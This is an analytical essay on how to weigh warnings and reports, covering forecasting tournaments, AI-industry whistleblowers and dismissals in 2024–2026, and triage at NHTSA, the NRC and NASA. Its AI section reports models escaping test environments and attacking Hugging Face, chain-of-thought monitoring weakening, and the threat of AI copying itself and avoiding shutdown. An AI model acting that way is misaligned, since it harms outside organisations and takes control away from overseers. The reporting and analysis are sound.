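A prosecutor who opens a case only when the report is more likely true than false will catch five firms without whistleblower protection and none with it. Firms that expect this have less reason to obey the law. With protection, a prosecutor willing to act on a 10% chance that a report is true will investigate all 35 reports and catch 15 firms instead of five. Protection can therefore help or harm, depending on the threshold for investigating and on whether there is enough money to handle the extra reports.

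In the experiment, protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misconduct but did not produce the gains in detection and deterrence that the model predicted. An earlier draft, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), attributed this to fraudulent reports that weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate, and found that stricter, fact-based conditions for protection eased the problem. The published version concludes that false and less informative reports were not the only cause, so a company that screened out every invented report might still not see the predicted gains.

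Laboratory volunteers also lose a few dollars at most, while real whistleblowers can lose their careers, so the experiment is better evidence about how prosecutors respond to mixed reports than about how many employees would lie. Strict conditions can also deter honest reports. If the law protects only those who turn out to be right, an honest employee who is 17% sure of a serious hazard has good reason to keep quiet.

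### What a track record can show

Goldman thinks that past accuracy may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can later check forecasts that only experts can make. An ordinary person today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Goldman admits that novices seldom have records of past accuracy, and that a juror, for example, can't look up an expert witness's past predictions.

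Another problem for warners is that they warn rarely and even good ones are usually wrong. In the worked example, the chance that the warner's first three warnings are all false is 58%. The chance is 97% for someone whose warnings carry no information and are therefore right 1% of the time. A manager who initially thought a warner was equally likely to be either type should still see a 37% chance of the warner being the good one after three false alarms, though many managers would have stopped listening by then.

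Regular forecasters leave a better record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported that the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that the debate did little to close.

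By mid-2025 some of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Three questions were about how well AI would do by June 2025 on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Another was about when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

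| Average probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but the institute's results don't support the conclusion that they are also right about extinction. Participants who did better on the short-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about the long-term risk of AI.

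They might not, and for good reason. A forecast of extinction combines several judgements, including how quickly AI will improve, whether powerful systems will act against people and whether anyone could stop them. The test scores and the Olympiad medal bear only on the speed of improvement. They give a superforecaster a reason to raise a low estimate that depended on slow progress, but little reason to raise one that depended on people keeping control of even very capable systems.

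Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens doesn't help either. Survival to the end of the century would hardly separate the two groups, since their figures give it probabilities of 97% and 99.6%. It would take something like 80 to 160 independent questions about events that rare to tell, with odds of 20 to 1, whether a forecaster is right to say 3% or 0.38%. Car insurers can easily collect that many results, but nobody would be alive to use the result of a human extinction.

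The remaining option is to look for earlier events to which the two sides assign different probabilities. The institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. They finished almost as far apart as they had begun, with typical estimates of about 20% and 0.1% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The most useful question they found was whether independent testers would show, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only a small part of the gap.

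## Warnings about AI since 2024 and how they were received

Nobody can test a forecast about human extinction in time to use the result, but people who work on AI also warn about problems that others could check within days, such as a company testing a new model without anyone monitoring it. Managers have sometimes ignored those warnings too.

### Staff who warned their own managers

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The New York Times read the messages, and Business Standard republished its report in India as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out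 of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

According to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company took every security report and concern seriously and had internal channels for them. He added that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its research.

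In the reported exchange, the executives didn't dispute what the employees told them, but they gave their schedule more weight than the risk. More evidence of the employees' reliability would have made little difference to the executives' answer.

An email sent before the attacks is weaker evidence that the employees were right than it seems, because journalists search for warnings after something has gone wrong.

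| | Staff who worry about nearly everything | Staff who worry selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Possible failures they warned about | 80 | 20 |
| Failures that happened after a warning | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Warnings that came to nothing | 76 | 16 |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 1 | 4.75 |

At both companies, a journalist who looks into incidents will find that four in five were preceded by a warning. The journalist can't judge whether the staff can tell real dangers from imaginary ones without also seeing the warnings that came to nothing, which stay in the company's files.

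The OpenAI emails are better supported than this, because they described how the company was already monitoring its models, which anyone with access could have checked. According to Yang, OpenAI admitted in September that a search of its records had found several earlier occasions when models reached the internet without permission and nobody noticed. This is direct evidence that the monitoring missed things. The public still can't tell whether the measures the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

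Managers became more receptive after the incidents. In late September OpenAI postponed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Ignoring the researchers had become much riskier, though they had probably not become more persuasive.

Five people told Reuters that other OpenAI employees had been warning senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 that the company would be easy to steal from, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said the company kept most of its code in a single store, where anyone with access could read the technical details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate stores with strict controls, and that the main store doesn't contain the models' weights,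 the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The code store's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. A manager who had reasonably set the warning aside in 2022 would have needed to reconsider it. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security.

In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. Several former employees said they weren't surprised, but a hidden microphone has little to do with who can read the code. A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to identify executives likely to meet Saudi ministers, which is closer to what the staff had feared. The public record can't settle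 whether a foreign government has ever taken OpenAI's technology, since a careful thief leaves few traces and a company that finds some has reasons not to disclose them.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

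OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though never in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told it was for opening an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of clicking on the message.

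Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its findings or the policies it relied on. Even if the dismissals were fair, they could discourage other staff from speaking. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure they aren't doing the same, and the easiest way to be safe is to talk less to auditors. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups, and publishing those rules would help whichever account is true.

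Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The letter also warns that models are becoming harder to monitor this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees, and the letter quotes him as calling the method "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The people who gave the warning still lost their jobs, whatever the reason.

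They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end METR's work. This seems to have been too pessimistic, since METR was one of the four outside assessors OpenAI signed up in November.

### People who left

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little obligation to tell anyone, and use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from disclosing those risks. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

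The letter didn't disclose any specific danger, so outsiders had nothing to test. Its claim that staff were being silenced was well supported, though. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to make that promise when he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

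Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He began by saying that the people who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He accused the companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. The next month, he told New York City Council that leading companies don't know how to keep AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them, according to the Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

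Coxon's opening sentence makes a claim about what his colleagues think, which a junior employee like him is very well placed to report. Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher at Anthropic, publicly confirmed it, and Coxon's posts then began to attract wide attention. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the American government to regulate AI and slow it down. None of this shows that the colleagues are right. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments, so Hubinger's confirmation is much weaker evidence about the danger itself than about what people at Anthropic believe.

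Hubinger also estimated the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade, which Gold and colleagues report as under 10% and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported as above 10%. He soon added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present systems have little chance of gaining that kind of power. Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and built its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Its claim of openness did not address Coxon's charge of recklessness, because a company can be open about risks and still be reckless.

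David Robinson, who had led the transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that the errors become more dangerous as the models become more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited the company's failure to contain its models during testing. He also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. Readers can check much of it against incidents that OpenAI has admitted. OpenAI said that it was strengthening its controls and that it did slow down when necessary.

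On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published their letter and urged former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. The same day, Yoshua Bengio gave nearly the opposite advice in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Staff who stay can see hazards that nobody outside can, while those who leave can speak without asking permission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider notices eight hazards in ten and gets managers to act on a quarter of them, or two. Someone who has left hears of only three, but public pressure gets action on half of those, or one and a half on average. Staying is then slightly better. If managers act on only one in eight of the hazards the insider notices, the insider gets action on one, and leaving is better. The right choice therefore depends mainly on how readily each company's managers act on staff warnings, and Bengio's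 advice could be right for OpenAI and wrong for another company, or the reverse.

### Outside security researchers

Companies often judge the credibility of a security researcher who finds a way into their systems, though they shouldn't need to, because the researcher can demonstrate the flaw. Researchers told the New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages, its code and its users' chats, and that the company at first disregarded them.

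Yang's summary describes two cases. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron used a model made by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to find a flaw that would have exposed all of OpenAI's staff messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The researchers said OpenAI first objected to their testing methods. Its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was regrettable they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. By November OpenAI had hired them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

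In September the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that let an attacker who had already broken into someone's computer read all of their ChatGPT conversations. The foundation submitted the report through OpenAI's bug bounty program, and for a long time nothing happened. Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, then contacted people he knew at OpenAI, and Stuckey, and the report reached the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

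Wardle's report contained the same evidence both times, but only the second route worked. The first attempt failed because the official channel didn't deliver the report to anyone who could act on it, not because anyone had judged him unreliable. A researcher with the same finding but no friends at OpenAI might still be waiting for someone to act on it.

OpenAI has since raised its bug bounties. *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a plan to more than quadruple payments for critical findings, and *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) puts the top payment for exceptional ones at nearly $172,000. Larger bounties will bring in more reports, including more poor ones, and won't help if nobody reads the reports promptly.

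In October, Anthropic had a dispute with a security start-up called Cathedral. Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the material included details of pay and job offers, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward scheme. Cathedral replied that it had followed the normal standards for such research.

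There were reasons to question Cathedral's motives. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, describes the startup's links to Musk, who owns a competitor of Anthropic, and to DOGE, the US government cost-cutting body he led. A week after the story broke, OpenAI, another competitor, announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. A firm that sells security testing also benefits from publicity about hacking a well-known company.

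Those motives stopped mattering to the main claim once Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got in. Whether Cathedral broke the rules doesn't affect that claim either, although a company may fairly object if it did. Motives still matter only to the question of how much harm an attacker with worse intentions could have done from the same position. Cathedral had an interest in a high estimate and Anthropic in a low one, and nobody independent has published a view.

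### When the company itself gives the warning

Some of the gravest warnings come from the people who run AI companies. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the New York Times that he thought something would go wrong with somebody's AI system, "hopefully not ours". In September Pachocki warned that AI was gaining abilities faster than researchers were learning to monitor and control it. Altman and Amodei had both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

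Critics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings about their own products are advertising. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors, and strict rules could also shut out smaller competitors. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

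The arithmetic supports Newton. Suppose leaders would give such a warning 90% of the time if the hazard were real and, because of the publicity, 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 1% probability of the hazard to only 1.5%. Someone who thinks the warning is pure advertising, equally likely whether or not the hazard is real, should ignore it and has no reason to conclude that the product is safe. Many people do conclude this, but it would follow only if leaders were less likely to warn about real hazards than imaginary ones.

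The theory that these warnings are advertising fits a claim that a model is extraordinarily capable. It fits badly with Pachocki's admission that researchers are losing ground on monitoring, because that admission gives customers a reason to buy something else.

Critics also ask why anyone who believed these warnings would keep building AI. Continuing to build is some evidence of insincerity, but a company may sincerely want all companies to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. The way to tell is to see how it responds when offered a limit that would apply to all of them.

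### Whom the public believes

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that U.S. companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, the figure was 60% for those at universities and 39% for those at private companies. The survey asked about companies' conduct, though, and people who distrust a company's conduct may still believe what it admits about its own product.

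*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) describes an experiment that suggests why admissions can be persuasive. Schoolchildren received arguments about whether courts and prosecutors should have more power or less. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but when he argued for more, against his own interest, he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor or more so.

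If people are more credible when they argue against their own interest, then the credibility of an AI warning depends on what listeners think the speaker stands to gain. An executive who asks for regulation gains credibility, as a criminal who asks for stronger courts does, if listeners believe that regulation would hurt the company. Listeners who think it would keep out competitors will see the request as self-serving. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same AI warning from an executive, a former employee and a professor, and ask what they thought each speaker stood to gain. Without that question, an experiment could show which speaker was most persuasive but not why.

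People can only believe the warners they hear from. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and more than six times as many as from government. These figures predate ChatGPT and can't describe coverage in 2026, when employee resignations became news.

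Invitations to speak to lawmakers can be just as uneven. The US Senate's first private forum on AI, in September 2023, had more than 20 guests, including the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Union and civil rights leaders also came, as did Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the second face-analysis audit. Attendance is a poor measure of influence, but people who aren't invited have no chance to be believed there.

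### Present harms and loss of control

People who warn about AI also disagree about what to warn of. One group concentrates on harms that are already happening. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper published a reply. They objected to what they called "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds, and pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, people and companies cause these harms by choosing to deploy the systems, and talk of powerful machines hides who is responsible.

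The other group is most worried that people will lose control of AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own, and that nobody knows how to ensure those goals are the intended ones. Such a system might win people's trust, gather resources and copy itself, and by the time the harm was obvious it might be too late to intervene. They want companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also acknowledge present harms and expect more capable systems to make many of them worse.

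Much of the disagreement is about how to act on a probability that nobody can measure. Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match are documented, so a regulator can estimate how likely the harm is and how severe. For loss of control, the potential loss is so large that even a tiny probability would justify acting. Critics can fairly say that almost any frightening story would pass this test, so it can't help people choose between stories. Those who give the warnings can reply that waiting for measured harm works only if people survive the first case. Both points are sound, and together they suggest spending first on inexpensive precautions and on measurements that would narrow the range of probabilities, such as tests of whether models escape from their test environments.

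Both groups could cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. AI systems had acted outside their instructions and broken into other people's computers, as people worried about losing control had long predicted. But OpenAI's managers had also chosen to hurry its tests and turn away staff who wanted better monitoring, as Gebru and Bender would expect. Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, combined the two explanations. Yang reports his view that OpenAI had poor security and had carelessly trained its models in a way that inclined them towards dangerous behaviour.

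Each group has accused the other of using up attention, most often by claiming that talk of extinction distracts people from harms happening now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, then measured how worried people were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

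This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers have room for only one worry. It leaves open whether warnings about extinction draw money, legislation and officials' time away from other risks, which is the version of the charge that matters most to researchers and campaigners. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but legislative committees have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets, so they have to choose. Participants also saw the headlines only once and briefly, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. Settling the question would require a record of how much time and money committees and funders spent on each kind of risk before and after the warnings about extinction became prominent.

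## How other fields sort large numbers of reports

Legislators and foundations choose among a few prominent warnings. Other organisations receive thousands of reports a year and can investigate only some of them, so they first triage them by urgency and promise. The table compares four such systems with a fifth that handles only a few reports a year.

| System | Who may report | First screening | Who decides | What the sender hears back |
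|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety complaints | Anyone | Staff who cover that manufacturer read it | The regulator's defect investigators | An acknowledgement, and sometimes a call |
| Dissent at the US nuclear regulator | Its staff and contractors | A programme manager checks that it qualifies | A senior manager, advised by an independent panel | A decision with reasons |
| NASA's aviation reports | Anyone working in aviation | Analysts look for urgent hazards | Nobody rules on single reports | A dated receipt |
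| Company hotlines | Mainly employees | Compliance staff sort by subject | The company's own investigators | Varies by company |
| Software flaw reports | Anyone | Maintainers try to reproduce the flaw | The maintainers | A verdict, and often public credit |

### Complaints about cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can order a manufacturer to recall cars with a dangerous defect. It finds such defects mainly through complaints from the public, and in 2014 it received nearly 78,000. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015), a report by the Office of Inspector General at NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, describes how the agency sorted them. One employee read every complaint, about 330 each working day, and spent roughly half the day on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that left at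 most 44 seconds per complaint. The employee passed about one in ten to eight colleagues for closer reading, and there was no guarantee that anyone would look at the rest again.

The complaints were also hard to use. The screener estimated that between half and three-quarters named the wrong part, and that a quarter had too little information to show whether there was any danger.

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "on" position while they were moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. The recall grew to 8.7 million cars, and the defect has been linked to more than 110 deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had received 9,266 complaints about these models since 2003. In 2005 one owner wrote to the agency that the slightest touch could shut off her Chevrolet Cobalt on the road. Contractors had put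 an earlier complaint about the same fault in another model in the headlights category.

In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash worked out that the ignition switch had probably kept the air bags from opening. On NHTSA's public website, the trooper had found five complaints about Cobalts shutting off. Two NHTSA employees read the trooper's report and did not note the connection. That November a panel turned down a proposal to investigate the air bags, partly because its members misunderstood when air bags were supposed to open. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over.

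This miss could have happened without anyone doubting the owner or the trooper. As in Gogoll's invented insurance company, different people had the relevant facts, and the staff considering the air bags were not thinking about the switch.

NHTSA has since reorganised its divisions by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system. According to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), each complaint about a particular model goes to the division that covers its manufacturer, where staff read new complaints daily. This arrangement should make it easier to connect a switch problem with an air bag problem.

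A later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that the defects office had grown from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021. In 2019 the office judged that 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or 43%, needed further review, compared with one in ten in 2014, though the two figures may not measure the same step. The office opened only 88 formal investigations in 2019, partly because manufacturers often announced a recall first.

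The delays had moved to a later stage of the process. The auditors sampled 35 investigations, and 33 had missed their deadlines. Staff were supposed to give every suspected defect a priority score, but 74 of 182 had none, including reports of fires and fuel leaks. The auditors also followed ten of the highest-scoring problems. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of them, including three it had placed in its most serious risk class.

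The volume of complaints has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations in the year to March 2026. Mondaq's *Driving Into 2026* cites a reported cut of about 25% in NHTSA's staff during 2025, but that figure covers the whole agency and may not reflect staffing in the defects office.

People who complain to NHTSA usually hear little back. Its *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* explains that the agency receives too many reports to call everyone. It does publish the complaints, without personal details, so it could not plausibly tell an owner that nobody else had the problem, as the Post Office told sub-postmasters. Anyone can also formally petition NHTSA to investigate, and the agency must publish its reasons if it refuses. It should answer within 120 days, but one refusal took 695 days. Staff told the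 auditors that managers sometimes needed extra time to word refusals tactfully.

### What a substantiation rate leaves out

About 70% of the investigations that NHTSA's defects office opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. This substantiation rate may reflect caution as well as skill at picking out real defects, because the DOT Office of Inspector General found that officials preferred to open investigations likely to end in a recall. One division chief said that opening too many investigations that didn't lead to recalls could hurt the office's credibility with manufacturers. Partly for this reason, the office declined to investigate headlamp failures that had drawn about 400 complaints.

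Screeners adjusted their proposals to what their managers would accept. One did not propose an investigation of hoods that flew open while people were driving, because earlier proposals about hood latches had been rejected. In 2013 the office turned down 32 of 56 proposals about light vehicles and recorded no justification for 18 of them, so nobody could later check whether those rejections were right.

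An office can also have a high rate while leaving true reports uninvestigated. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 reports, of which 60 are true.

| | Strict office | Generous office |
|---|---|---|
| Reports investigated | 50 | 200 |
| Reports confirmed | 35 | 50 |
| Substantiation rate | 70% | 25% |
| True reports closed without investigation | 25 | 10 |

If each check costs 1 and each confirmed report averts a loss of 50, as in the earlier example, the generous office is worth 2,300 and the strict one 1,700, even though the strict office has the higher rate. The strict office could push its rate close to 100% by investigating only the ten most obvious cases, but it would then be worth even less.

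The bottom row of the table would not appear in either office's records. To estimate it, the strict office would have to reopen a random sample of its 950 closed reports. If it reopened 100 and found 3 true ones, its best estimate would be about 28 missed reports in total, but the real number could plausibly be from 6 to 80. True reports are rare among the closed ones, so a precise estimate needs a large sample. But even a small sample can show that an office with an excellent substantiation rate is missing many true reports.

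### Company hotlines

Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to give employees a confidential and anonymous way to report accounting problems. Many run a hotline that also takes complaints about safety, theft or harassment. A company's own staff normally investigate these reports and decide which ones count as substantiated.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from a large supplier of hotline services to more than 1,000 American listed companies. They found that companies whose hotlines received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them, though managers may read a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the next three years.

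This is a correlation, and well-run companies may attract both more reports and fewer lawsuits. It is still a reason not to reward managers for getting few hotline calls, since the easiest way to do that is to discourage people from calling.

Stubben and Welch found that managers substantiated second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones, although companies often take a report less seriously if the sender heard about the problem from someone else. One likely reason is that first-hand reports are often personal grievances, such as a quarrel with a supervisor that nobody else saw. Someone passing on what others have seen usually has less to gain, and there may be several witnesses.

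The finding shows that companies should not screen out second-hand reports, but it does not show that first-hand reports are less likely to be true. An employee may accurately report bullying that happened behind a closed door, and an investigator with only two conflicting accounts will record the report as unsubstantiated.

### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets any employee or contractor who thinks one of its established positions is wrong submit a written "differing professional opinion" (NRC, 2023). A separate procedure covers disagreements over drafts. A panel of experts who had no part in the disputed position reviews the submission, and the submitter is involved in setting up the panel. A senior manager then decides and must give the submitter reasons. Employees, but not contractors,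 can appeal to the head of operations or, in some cases, the commissioners.

With such a procedure, a Challenger engineer could have taken his objection to people outside the launch decision, and it would have stayed on file. But the 2023 rules set a target of 135 business days for a decision, or more than six months, which is far too slow for an objection made the night before a launch.

Few NRC staff use the process. According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 opinions since 2004, or two or three a year, and the agency had decided 24 of them. With so few cases, the agency can give each one a panel. The greater worry is staff who disagree but never file. In an agency-wide survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to use the process, 18% feared it could harm their careers, and 46% were unsure whether it would.

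People who had used it were more positive. The NRC surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight found the panel knowledgeable and impartial, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. The survey left out submitters who had left the agency, including any who had left unhappy. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy, and the NRC's summary gave no count of submitters who turned out to be right.

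A later internal NRC study of reprisals was less favourable. Lochbaum obtained it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and discusses it in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). In a 2015 survey, 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who had received a negative reaction after disagreeing. The study identified five possible cases of reprisal in three years. Lochbaum also highlights a 2016 survey of submitters in which 100% reported negative consequences, but acknowledges that only one person may have answered it.

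In March 2026 the NRC shortened the process to a target of 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will work only on that case until they finish. They will first check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, then use a new screening tool to rank its importance for safety. More important issues will get more resources. Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, said the old process was slow and that many of the issues were not very significant for safety.

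The faster process could help dissenters, because an answer within a month can still affect a decision. But an employee and the agency may disagree about how dangerous something is, and if the agency's view determines the ranking, the employee's objection will get a brief review because of the same judgment the employee is disputing. Two trials averaged 7.5 days, but both involved disagreements over drafts, so they are weak evidence of how the process will handle a dispute over a settled position.

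### Aviation reports that nobody judges

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend, and all 92 people on board died. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which does not license pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

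Analysts with aviation experience read the reports and may phone a sender for more detail. They then remove the names, and date-stamp and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They don't decide whether the sender is right or who was to blame. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can act on it. Many of the reports go into a public database.

The receipt is valuable because the FAA will usually not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an accidental violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. In the model by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protecting whistleblowers gave employees facing dismissal a reason to invent misconduct. NASA's scheme gives people little reason to lie. Pilots gain protection only by describing events that could get them into trouble, and they can't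 use a report to damage a colleague because NASA removes the names.

NASA never rules a report true or false, so its reporting system has no false alarm rate or substantiation rate. The system also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report and some do so mainly for the protection. It is good at uncovering kinds of mistakes nobody had thought to look for.

NASA also can't order anyone to fix a hazard. Over the years, pilots had used the system to report close encounters with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport, but the people who could have moved the helicopter routes hadn't done so. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided there, killing 67 people.

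### Software flaws and working demonstrations

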